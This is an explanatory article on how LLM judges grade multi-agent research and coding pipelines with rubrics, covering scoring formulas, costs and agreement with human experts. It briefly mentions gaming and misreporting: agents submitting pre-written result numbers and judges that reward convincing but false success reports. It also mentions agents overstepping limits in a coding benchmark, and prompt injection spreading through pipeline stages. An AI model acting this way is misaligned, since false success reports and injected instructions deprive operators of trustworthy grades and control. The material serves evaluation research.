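# Grading the work of LLM agents with rubric-based judges: reliability, and manipulation through the judge's input

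## What are second-stage agents, and why do other models grade them?

Software that answers long research questions or works through large collections of files now often divides the job among several language models that run in stages, each passing text to the next. Another model, the judge, then grades the finished product against a written list of requirements. Companies and researchers use these grades to compare systems and decide which versions to release, and some also use them to train new models. How much the grades can be trusted depends on how accurate the judge is and who can influence what it reads.

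### Agents and stages

A large language model (LLM) on its own turns one text into another. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act. For example, the model requests a web search, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. Each request is a tool call. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The full record of a run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, is the agent's trajectory. Anthropic's later guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that grading an agent means grading the model and the surrounding program together, since neither does the work alone.

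Suppose an operator, the person or company running a pipeline of agents, wants a report on how cities have paid for flood defences. The pipeline starts with forty first-stage agents, which work on raw material such as documents, web pages or code and pass on their results. In this case, each one reads some web pages and writes notes. A second-stage agent works mainly from the output of first-stage agents. This pipeline has one, which merges the forty sets of notes into a report. The judge then grades the report on twenty criteria, which together form the rubric. Each criterion states one requirement, for instance that the report names the source of every cost figure. The judge's decision on whether a criterion is met is called a verdict, and so is its decision on the report as a whole.

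Research groups run smaller versions of the same arrangement. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) for agents that write research reports, along with a standard pipeline that can run different models. A planner splits the question into three parts, and three research units work on them at the same time. Each unit can make up to fifteen tool calls to search and open pages in a frozen copy of Wikipedia, and returns short notes. The pipeline then checks once for gaps and may add a fourth unit. A final stage writes the report from the original question and all the notes, and a judge grades it against a rubric that none of the agents has seen.

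Systems split the work among agents mainly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Forty agents can read far more pages than one, provided each condenses what it has read before passing it on. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test of its own product, using models that newer ones have since replaced. The company attributed much of the advantage to the amount of text that a group of agents processes, about fifteen times as much as an ordinary chat. Most of that processing can happen in the first stage. When Huang and colleagues ran an open-source system, LangChain Open Deep Research, on 24 of their tasks, about 92% of the model's responses went into summarising web pages, and the reader of the final report sees none of those summaries.

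"Second-stage" describes an agent's position in a pipeline and is not a standard technical term. Developers use many other names for agents in that position. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-source research systems, all of which have a searcher that condenses the pages a search engine returns, a researcher that writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. One of the three adds a reporter, which writes the report a chapter at a time. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), the agents are a Collector, an Evaluator and a Decider, and the Decider assigns the final label without seeing the original text.

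In systems with three or more layers, whether an agent is second-stage depends on which other agent it is compared with. The researcher in these systems builds on the searcher's work and supplies the orchestrator. The kind of model in the second position also varies. Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, uses one of the strongest available models as orchestrator and a small one as researcher, while another, TrajectoryKit, runs the same small model in every role. But all second-stage agents write about material they know mostly, or only, through other agents' accounts of it.

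### The judge as a function

A judge is a language model, with or without tools, that reads an output and returns a verdict on it. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as a function:

R = P(Xₙ, C)

Xₙ is the set of n samples being evaluated. C is the evaluation context, which may hold instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier messages. P is the function the language model computes, and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a preference, sometimes with a written explanation.

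The judge's task depends on n. With n = 1, it grades one output, such as the flood report, which it marks on twenty criteria. With n = 2, it compares two outputs, such as reports by different second-stage agents from the same forty sets of notes, and names the better one. With n greater than 2, it ranks the outputs. Unless ties are allowed, the judge must name a winner even when both reports in a comparison are poor, whereas it can mark all twenty criteria "not met" when grading a single report. Comparisons therefore suit a developer choosing between two models, but they give little help to an operator who needs to know whether a particular report is good enough to send out.

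The formula also shows that the verdict depends on C as much as on the report. The same model with a reworded rubric or different instructions is, strictly, a different judge, so an operator who is told that a model "is a good judge" also needs to know which rubric and instructions it was used with.

In practice the operator combines the output, the trajectory and the rubric (Xₙ and C) into a packet, which is the text the judge receives. A judge without tools has to decide from the packet and whatever it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of judge from one that runs its own checks before deciding, such as opening a document or rerunning code. For example, a judge without tools can see that the flood report cites a page about Rotterdam, but it would need tools to open the page and read it.

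Text in the packet is trusted if only the pipeline's operator could have written it, as with the rubric. It is untrusted if anyone else could have, which includes any web page the forty agents open and any note or report that repeats the page's words. The distinction matters because once one stage accepts hostile text, later stages receive it as trusted input (*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, 2026). Such text may include a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction.

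### Why people do not grade everything

Developers still measure every other grader against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. You et al. note that these limits matter most where grading has to run continuously, as it does during training or on a large public leaderboard.

Grading a large benchmark by hand would take years of work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed about 500 person-hours of skilled labour to label 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, or roughly twelve minutes a verdict. The benchmark of Huang and colleagues has 44,102 criteria spread over 144 questions, and sixteen agents answered every question, so a full evaluation takes about 706,000 verdicts. At twelve minutes each, people would need some 140,000 hours, or about seventy years of full-time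 work. This is an overestimate, because the twelve minutes include a second, independent labelling and a review of disagreements, and a person who has read a report once can check many criteria against it. Even a tenth of the total would be seven years. The LLM judge graded all 2,304 reports for $629.11, about $0.27 a report and less than a tenth of a cent a verdict.

Ordinary code is cheaper still, and it is better for some criteria. A deterministic check, such as a test of whether a cited page exists, gives the same answer every time. But code is poor at grading free text. Older automatic measures such as BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, and two excellent reports on flood defences might share very few. Anthropic's comparison of graders describes code as fast and reproducible but notes that it can fail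 a valid answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. A language model can recognise that a report meets a requirement regardless of the wording.

Developers who use judges still rely on people, mostly to check a sample of the judge's grades and to look for faults that nobody thought to put in the rubric. At Anthropic, human testers noticed that early versions of the research system tended to choose pages written to rank high in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The developers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions.

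### What a verdict is for

The most visible use of verdicts is the benchmark score. Huang and colleagues combined theirs into a coverage figure for each agent. Claude Opus 5 came first at 57.04% and Grok 4.5 second at 50.98%. Each percentage is based on thousands of separate decisions by the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Verdicts can also be used to filter outputs. The operator of the flood pipeline might generate five reports and pass on only those that meet at least sixteen of the twenty criteria. Developers filter training data in the same way. In one pipeline that *Autodata* (2026) describes, an agent reads a computer-science paper and writes a question with a reference answer and a rubric. A second agent checks, among other things, whether the question reveals its answer, and a main agent repeats the cycle until it accepts the question.

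A gate before release applies to a version of the system rather than to a single output. If the operator replaces the model that merges the notes, the new version must first produce reports on a fixed set of old questions, and it goes into service only if those reports do about as well as the previous version's. Anthropic's guide recommends that such regression tests have a pass rate close to 100%, so that any fall signals a fault. The guide cites Descript, whose agent edits video, as a company that moved from manual grading to model graders. Descript's product team writes the criteria, people recheck the graders from time to time, and the company keeps separate sets of tests for measuring quality and catching regressions.

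The fourth use is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded kinds of output become more likely. A judge can supply the reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its subagents together, using two judges. One compares the main agent's final answer with a known correct answer. The other grades each subagent's report, and its labels affect only how credit for the team's result is assigned, not the reward itself. The second judge does not see the final answer, so a subagent that correctly rules out a plausible candidate can earn a "helpful" label regardless of how the main agent later uses the finding.

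A judge's accuracy matters more when its grades are used as a training reward than when they are used in a benchmark, because the model adapts to whatever the judge accepts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts an agent's claims without checking them. Such a judge may reward convincing but false reports of success, and training then makes those reports more common.

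Some systems learn from verdicts without retraining. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 finance tasks in sequence. After each task, a judge applied a rubric that finance experts had written and told the agent which shortcomings had lost it points, and the agent stored the lessons as notes or reusable procedures. Agents that kept this memory scored 9.33 to 19.37 points higher on a 100-point scale than the same agents with their memory wiped before every task. The same judge supplied the feedback and measured the improvement, so part of the gain could in principle reflect skill at pleasing that judge. However, a financial expert who separately graded the reports from one run gave very similar scores.

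### From one score to many criteria

The use of language models as judges took shape in 2023. The MT-Bench study had a model choose the better of two chatbot answers, a job researchers had until then given to human raters. G-Eval gave the model explicit criteria to apply. You et al. treat the two studies as representative of the early lines of work, one on the form of the judgment and the other on what the judge receives alongside the output. Once such judges agreed with people well enough on many open-ended tasks, developers began using their verdicts to compare models, to filter data and as rewards.

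An overall score worked tolerably for short answers. It works less well for a report of several thousand words, because a single number easily hides a serious error, as Peng and colleagues argue. If the flood report receives seven out of ten, the operator cannot tell whether the second-stage agent invented a cost figure or merely left out a city. Twenty verdicts show which requirement failed. They are also easier for people to check, since experts who disagree about whether a report deserves a seven can usually agree on whether it names the source of its figures.

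The number of criteria has grown quickly. In mid-2025, Anthropic graded its research system on five broad criteria: whether claims match their sources, whether citations are accurate, whether the report covers everything the user requested, how good the sources are, and whether the agent used its tools sensibly. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues used about 306 criteria for each question, each tied to a single relation between two Wikipedia articles. For a question about the origins of roguelike video games, one criterion requires the report to state that *Rogue* (1980) gave the genre its name, and another that Ken Arnold wrote the first version of the programming library *Rogue* used to draw its screen.

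## How does a rubric become a score?

To score the second-stage agent's report on flood defences, someone first has to write the criteria. A program then builds the packet, calls the judge, reads its answer, combines the verdicts into a number and stores the judge's reasons. These steps are simple, but the choices made in them can change a score by more than the difference between two competing systems.

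### Writing the criteria

The operator has to decide how many reports one rubric will cover. A general rubric, such as Anthropic's five broad criteria, can be reused for each new question without changes. It can require accurate citations, but it cannot require a section on the Thames Barrier, because it must also fit a report on school meals.

Task-specific rubrics can be that exact, but they take a long time to write. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research requests, each with its own list of 20 to 43 criteria. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the 2,593 criteria. Building the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours a request. That is reasonable for a test that many developers will reuse, but not feasible for an operator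 whose users ask something new every day.

Some groups write fewer rubrics or have a model draft them. Deng and colleagues wrote one rubric for each kind of recurring financial work, such as analysing a company's accounts, and applied it to six cases. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark of errors by legal agents, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a checklist from each question and its verified answer, and legal experts then inspected every item. The benchmark has 3,414 questions, so writing the rubrics from scratch at 28 hours each would have taken more than 95,000 hours.

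Whatever its scope, a rubric depends on the quality of its individual criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source program for running grading pipelines and takes its advice on criteria from educational testing. Each criterion should cover one property. For example, "The response is accurate and well-written" has no right verdict for a report that is accurate but badly written. A criterion should also describe something a grader can observe, such as citations of at least three peer-reviewed sources, rather than a general quality such as excellent research.

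In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubric writers kept splitting each requirement into narrower ones until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass/fail criteria in total. One of the original authors helped to write each paper's rubric, which took several weeks.

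### Met, unmet or partly met

A criterion can allow two verdicts or several. Partial credit seems fairer to a report that names the source of most, but not all, of its cost figures. But graders must then agree on what counts as partly meeting the criterion.

Sharma and colleagues tested how well three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed with nine experts when verdicts had three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied) and when they had two. They measured agreement with macro F1. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that it matches. Macro F1 is the average over the kinds, and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a gain of roughly 0.2.

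Sharma and colleagues got this gain by counting every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not satisfied" and recalculating the agreement, without asking the judges again. This removed all disagreements between those two verdicts. Having fewer options also raises the score of a judge that guesses at random, from about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts to 0.50 with two, a difference of 17 points. The comparison therefore supports yes/no scoring as the more repeatable choice, but it doesn't establish that a judge decides better when it has only two options. Partial credit also did little for the benchmark's main purpose, since the three research systems finished in the same order under both schemes, with scores six to eight points lower under yes/no scoring.

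Graded criteria are easier to defend when the rubric's author says what earns each level. In the accounts rubric of Deng and colleagues, a report earns five points on one criterion if it calculates and interprets three named measures of earnings quality, three points for two measures, and one point for a single measure or for measures without interpretation. The judge can count measures instead of deciding what "partly" means. Vaguer levels are harder to judge. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, the judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time on four scales such as helpfulness, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On the only yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, it was right 87% of the time.

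The wording of the criteria also affects agreement between the judge and the experts. Many criteria in ResearchRubrics include short examples of what would count, and agreement fell by one to four points when Sharma and colleagues removed them. When they had a language model expand each criterion to about a hundred words, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, leaving it at 0.51 to 0.56 for yes/no verdicts, close to guessing. The model had instructions to add missing information and specific examples, so the judge was probably checking requirements that the experts had never graded.

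### Building the packet

With a rubric in hand, the operator has to choose what else the judge will read. The harness of Deng and colleagues, the program that runs the agents and the judge, has an unusually clear answer. Its judge is Claude Code, an agent program that can open files, running on Claude Opus 4.6. For every task the harness creates a separate workspace with three items in it:

- `input/`, the case files that the agent also received;
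- `RUBRIC.md`, the rubric;
- `model_result.md`, the agent's finished report.

The judge doesn't receive the agent's trajectory, the lessons the agent has stored from earlier tasks, or the experts' reference answer. It can recalculate a profit margin from the original accounts, but it can't check how the agent arrived at its figure. The agent doesn't receive the rubric. The same judge grades four agent programs, all running on Qwen3.7-Max, so a difference between their scores cannot come from a change of grader.

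In PaperBench, an agent submits a folder of code instead of a report, so the judge needs more elaborate input. The harness first copies the folder to a fresh machine and runs the agent's script. What the judge sees then depends on the type of criterion. For a criterion about whether the code implements a method correctly, it sees the source code and the script. For one about whether an experiment ran, it also sees the log of the run. For one about matching the paper's results, it sees no source code, only the script, the log and the files that the run produced, so an agent cannot earn the point with numbers it wrote into a file beforehand.

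Each call also includes the paper, the full rubric and the criterion to grade. A submission is often too long to fit with these, so the judge ranks its files by relevance and reads only the top ten. This can leave out a file needed to grade the criterion.

Ordinary code makes some decisions before the judge grades anything. A submission without the required script scores zero on every criterion about running experiments or matching results. Another program searches the agents' logs for banned websites, such as those hosting the original authors' code, and people review whatever it finds. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way.

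Snorkel AI's web page *PaperBench* (2026) describes an extension of the benchmark called PaperBench+. According to Snorkel, which supplies data for training and testing models, the extension consists of harder, original replication tasks written by experts. Original tasks are appealing because the 20 papers in the first benchmark date from 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Calling the judge and reading its answer

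The harness can send the judge one criterion at a time or several together. PaperBench makes a separate request for each criterion, an average of about 416 per submission. Deng and colleagues give their judge the whole rubric, which has 32 criteria for company accounts, and let it work through them in one session. Zhou and colleagues use seven prompts, one for each family of errors, such as misused legal authorities or faulty tool calls.

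When a judge grades several criteria in the same call, its verdict on one can influence its verdict on another. A judge that has just found the flood report clearly structured may grade its sources more leniently, as human examiners sometimes do. Rao and Callison-Burch make one criterion per call the default in Autorubric for this reason. The drawback is that the judge has to reread the whole report for each criterion.

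Pipelines also differ in how strictly they tell the judge to read. Autorubric's default prompt lets a report satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or logical implication. The prompt that Sharma and colleagues used tells the judge to consider only what is explicitly in the document. Suppose the flood report gives twelve cost figures in a table and names the city budget as its source once, in the sentence above the table. A judge using the first prompt will probably accept that every figure has a source, but one using the second may well not. Neither verdict is a mistake, but an operator who changes the prompt halfway through a comparison will see scores change for reasons unrelated to the reports.

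An operator can also show the judge a few outputs that people have already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on chemistry students' exam answers. With five graded examples for each criterion, the judge's accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors.

The judge answers in text that a program has to turn into data, so pipelines usually require a fixed format with named fields. Autorubric requires two fields, a status of "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and an explanation of one or two sentences that cites the report. Sharma and colleagues require six, including a verdict, a numerical score, a confidence level, quotations from the document and a list of missing elements. Extra fields help a person who later checks the verdict, but they can contradict each other, such as when a verdict of "satisfied" appears beside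 a score of 0.5. If an answer breaks the format, the program can't count it and must either ask the judge again or record the result as missing.

### From verdicts to a score

Most rubrics give their criteria different weights, and many include penalties for faults. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a requirement without which the report fails, and smaller positive weights mark features that are merely desirable. A common formula for the score is:

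score = (points earned − penalties triggered) / (total points of all positive criteria)

Suppose the rubric for the flood report has only four criteria. The report earns five points if it names the source of every cost figure, three if it covers all the cities the user listed, and two if it states which year's prices it uses. It loses four points if any figure contradicts the page it cites. The report names its sources and the price year but leaves out a city, and one of its figures contradicts the cited page. Its score is (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10, or 0.30.

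Now suppose the judge misses the wrong figure. The score more than doubles to 7/10, or 0.70, even though the judge got three of its four verdicts right. In general, a wrong verdict on a yes/no criterion changes the score by that criterion's weight divided by the positive total, here 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.4. An accuracy measure that counts all verdicts equally can therefore be high even when the score is badly off.

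Penalties cause two further complications. First, when a criterion describes a fault, "met" means the report has that fault, and a judge can get this backwards. Autorubric's prompt addresses this by having the judge decide, for every criterion, only whether the thing described is present. A report that mentions an error only to warn against it does not count as making it. Second, penalties can outweigh the points earned. If the flood report had met only the price-year criterion and still triggered the penalty, the formula would give −0.20. Autorubric raises any negative result to zero, so a misleading report can score the same as a blank page.

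Deng and colleagues do not let a report's merits offset its financial compliance issues, such as invented financial data or a promise that a loan will go through. They report the number of these issues alongside the score out of 100, so a forbidden promise remains visible even when a polished report scores well.

A judge sometimes lacks the information to assess a criterion. For example, it cannot tell whether a report quotes the cost tables correctly if the attachment containing them is missing. Letting the judge answer "cannot assess" prevents a forced guess, but the operator still has to decide how that answer affects the score. By default, Autorubric drops the criterion from the calculation. If the judge could not assess the coverage of cities, the flood report would score 3/7, or 0.43, because the maximum falls from ten points to seven. If it could not assess the penalty criterion, the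 score would be 0.70, the same as if it had looked for the fault and found none. Autorubric can also treat the answer as a failure or give partial credit. Deng and colleagues instead decide this separately for each criterion. For example, a report that omits an analysis of unpaid customer bills still gets full marks if the case files contain no details of them and the report correctly says so.

In a flat list, splitting a criterion can give its subject more weight than the author intended. If the author replaces the criterion about sources with ten, one for each city, and gives each the original weight, sourcing counts ten times as much. PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree to prevent this. The judge grades only the criteria at the ends of the branches, and each higher point gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to a single score at the top. If sourcing carries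 half the weight at the top level and has ten equal criteria beneath it, each is worth 0.05 of the total. Splitting those criteria further reduces the weight of each one but leaves sourcing at half.

With a panel of judges, the program must combine their verdicts on each criterion before calculating the score. Autorubric offers a majority vote, a weighted vote, a rule that all judges must agree, and a rule that one "met" is enough. Suppose only one of three judges spots the wrong figure in the flood report. Under a majority vote, the penalty doesn't apply and the score is 0.70, while under the one-is-enough rule, the score is 0.30. The second rule catches more real faults, but it also lets a single mistaken judge impose a penalty. Adding judges doesn't always improve the verdicts. In one test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a panel of three different models matched the reference labels slightly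 less often than its best member did alone.

The final score also depends on the judge, so a coverage score means little unless the judge is named. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three commercial research systems on 65 questions with 931 criteria, using the same rubrics and formula with two judges. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, while Google's scored 0.692 and 0.810. Changing the judge moved OpenAI's score by 15 points, more than the gap between the two systems, which was seven points with Claude and four with Gemini. Both judges put Google's system first, but the benchmark's creators, using an older Claude model, had put OpenAI's ahead by one point.

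### Keeping the reasons

An operator who sees a score of 0.30 can read the judge's stored reasons to find out what was wrong. In one case from Deng and colleagues, the judge listed six faults in a company analysis. One was a gross margin of 40.02% where the accounts gave 41.00%, outside the rubric's tolerance of half a percentage point. The harness returned the list to the agent, which made nine changes to its reusable procedure for such work, including an instruction to recalculate the margin from revenue and cost. Across the benchmark, agents that received reasons like these scored about four to eight points higher than agents that received a complete reference answer instead. A reference answer is one example of a good report, and the agent has to work out which differences from it matter.

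Reasons also let a person check the judge. Zhou and colleagues have their judge mark the part of the trajectory responsible for each error, so a reviewer can go straight to the step where, for example, a legal agent misread a statute. But a stored explanation is not a record of how the judge decided. Autorubric's format puts the verdict before the explanation, and a model writes in order, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, the explanation can only justify a verdict it has already given. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves call such explanations rationalisations after the fact and do not accept them as a substitute for human review.

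A useful record includes what produced the score, along with the score itself and the reasons for it. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades people instead of agents, mainly medical students in recorded exercises, and has handled more than 7,000 recordings and written pieces since 2023. It stores every grade with the exact rubric, input, prompt and model that produced it. If any of the four changes, the system records a new grade instead of correcting the old one. Each model score is provisional until a human reviewer accepts or overrides it. An operator who later finds that the flood rubric was ambiguous could use such a record to see which old scores depended on it.

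### What the grading costs

The number of calls to the judge is the number of reports times the number of packets per report times the number of votes. For 10,000 reports and 20 criteria, the choices require the following numbers of calls.

| Criteria per call | Votes | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 30,000 |

The price of a call depends mostly on how much the judge has to read. A demonstration run of Autorubric graded 11 short answers about the Industrial Revolution on five criteria for nine cents, or about a sixth of a cent per verdict. PaperBench's judge cost about $66 per submission in 2025, or roughly 16 cents per verdict, because each call included a research paper, a long rubric and up to ten files of code. At those rates, 600,000 calls would cost about $1,000 with Autorubric and about $95,000 with PaperBench. The cost of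 grading research reports falls somewhere in between. Reports from Google's system in ResearchRubrics averaged about 12,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for text, so over 600,000 calls the judge would read some seven billion tokens of reports alone. Many providers charge less for text that is repeated from one call to the next, which offsets part of the cost of making separate calls.

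A cheaper judge can be more accurate. When Starace and colleagues compared judges with human graders, o1-mini cost $72 a paper and reached an F1 of 0.78, while GPT-4o cost $120 and reached 0.73. Shortening the rubric also saves money, but it can change what the score measures. A cheaper version of PaperBench keeps only the criteria about writing code and skips running it, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. For the one model that Starace and colleagues report, this version's scores correlated only weakly with those of the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

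Shakur and colleagues instead spend money in stages. Their system first checks the files and estimates the cost without calling a model. It then grades a small sample and starts the full run only after someone has looked at the results. For the flood pipeline, a trial on 50 reports with three votes on each criterion would take 3,000 calls, enough to expose a badly worded criterion before the operator pays for the other 597,000.

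## How often do judges agree with human experts?

Developers measure a judge's accuracy by giving it outputs that human experts have already graded and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Published results range from moderate to nearly perfect agreement. Some of this variation comes from real differences between judges and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers measure agreement and which human verdicts they treat as correct.

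### Counting agreement

When an expert and a judge grade the same N yes/no criteria, each criterion falls into one of four groups:

| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | a | b |
| Judge: unmet | c | d |

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the verdicts match:

raw agreement = (a + d) / N

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the met criteria that the judge recognises as met and the unmet criteria that it recognises as unmet:

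balanced accuracy = ½ × [a / (a + c) + d / (b + d)]

Macro F1, the measure Sharma and colleagues used, also gives both verdicts equal weight, but it lowers the score of a judge that gives either verdict too freely:

F1 for "met" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for "unmet" = 2d / (2d + b + c)

macro F1 = the average of the two

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ. Chance here means that each grader keeps its own share of "met" verdicts but hands them out at random:

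kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a convention Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

Raw agreement misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose experts grade 100 criteria from flood reports and mark 90 as met. A judge that answers "met" every time, without reading anything, agrees with them 90% of the time. It recognises every met criterion and no unmet one, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Chance agreement is also 90%, which makes its kappa 0. Now suppose another judge does read the reports, and recognises 81 of the 90 met criteria and 8 of the 10 unmet ones. Its raw agreement is a point lower, although it is obviously the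 better judge:

| Measure | Always answers "met" | Reads the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Kappa depends on the share of criteria that the experts marked as met. If they had marked 50 criteria as met and 50 as unmet, a judge with the same error rates would still have a balanced accuracy of 85%, but its kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.53. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the share of met criteria is similar.

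In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search code for faults, and the grading decisions are split almost evenly between the two verdicts. The judge matched the majority of three human graders on 556 of 600 decisions, or 92.7%. Chance agreement was 50.6%, so kappa was (0.927 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.85.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human graders on one kind of violation but fell just below zero on two others, which the paper attributes to the rarity of violations. For example, if 2 of 100 runs contain a violation and the judge flags two different runs, raw agreement is 96% but kappa is −0.02. With so few violations, the kappa estimate is very uncertain, but the low value still reflects a real failure, since the judge in this example missed both violations.

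### RuVerBench

RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues published in June 2026, tests judges on long outputs from agents. Each of its 2,458 cases consists of one output, one criterion and a human label. The criteria come from four existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. Some outputs are research reports, and others are full trajectories of coding agents, which can run to 180 turns.

Two groups of people, a hired team and an internal group, labelled every case without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdicts. The hired team was chosen by a pilot test from four candidates for the reports and five for the trajectories. Both groups had instructions to accept clear paraphrases, to add no requirements beyond those in the criterion, and not to count an announced plan as a completed action. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.808. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the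 roughly 235 cases on which the groups disagreed and settled the final labels.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Share of criteria met | 39% | 83% |
| Best judge's balanced accuracy | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference score | 94.49 | 90.50 |

The best of the 18 judges did about as well as people. The human reference score is the average of the two groups' scores against the final labels. For trajectories, those two scores were far apart, at 94.76 for the hired team and 86.24 for the internal group, with GPT-5.4 in between. The comparison favours the humans because the final labels came from their own labels. When both groups made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the case, and a judge that got it right was marked wrong.

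At these error rates, a judge grading 20 criteria would get about one verdict wrong on the flood report and about two wrong on a coding trajectory.

In research reports, judges did best on format and worst on logic and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. In trajectories, judges had the most difficulty with tool use and compliance with rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tool use. A missing heading is easy to spot, but a judge may have to check dozens of calls to decide whether an agent used its tools correctly. The tool-use scores are also less certain because they are based on only about 90 cases. If 17% of those are unmet, as in the trajectories overall, one wrong verdict on an unmet criterion lowers the category score by about three points.

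Peng and colleagues link the judges' lower scores on trajectories to the trajectories' length and complexity. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their criteria and in the share of criteria that the agents met, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The gap between reports and trajectories matters most for cheap judges. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 88.1 on reports, within seven points of the leader, but only 71.6 on trajectories. An operator who tests such a judge on reports learns little about how well it will grade trajectories.

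### Where the judges went wrong

Peng and colleagues read through wrong verdicts by leading judges and found two main kinds of error. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as complete. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a particular statistical test and industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion, but Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met. In the flood report, a judge would make the same kind of error if it passed the sourcing criterion when only eleven of the twelve cost figures had a source.

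In the other kind of error, the judge adds a requirement. One report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories, and the human label for the criterion was "met". Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a more familiar rule. In one case, the criterion required an answer in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that had answered in English, the language of the user's request. In a simplified example based on a real case, an agent discloses a hidden instruction not to reveal a secret key while refusing to reveal the key. The criterion requires the agent to keep its hidden instructions private, but the judge passes it for refusing to reveal the key.

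The leading judges mostly made different mistakes. The wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% for reports and 20.6% for trajectories. This low overlap is also indirect evidence that the human labels are sound, because an incorrect label would tend to make all three judges appear wrong on the same verdict.

A judge's strictness depended on the type of output it graded. GPT-5.4 was strict with trajectories, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient with reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with trajectories and strict with reports. An operator who wants a strict judge therefore has to test it on the type of output it will grade.

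### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested three changes to the grading procedure, using six judges and a fixed fifth of the cases. The first was the wording of the prompt. A strict version told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On reports, it changed judges' scores by between −4.0 and +1.0 points. On trajectories, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

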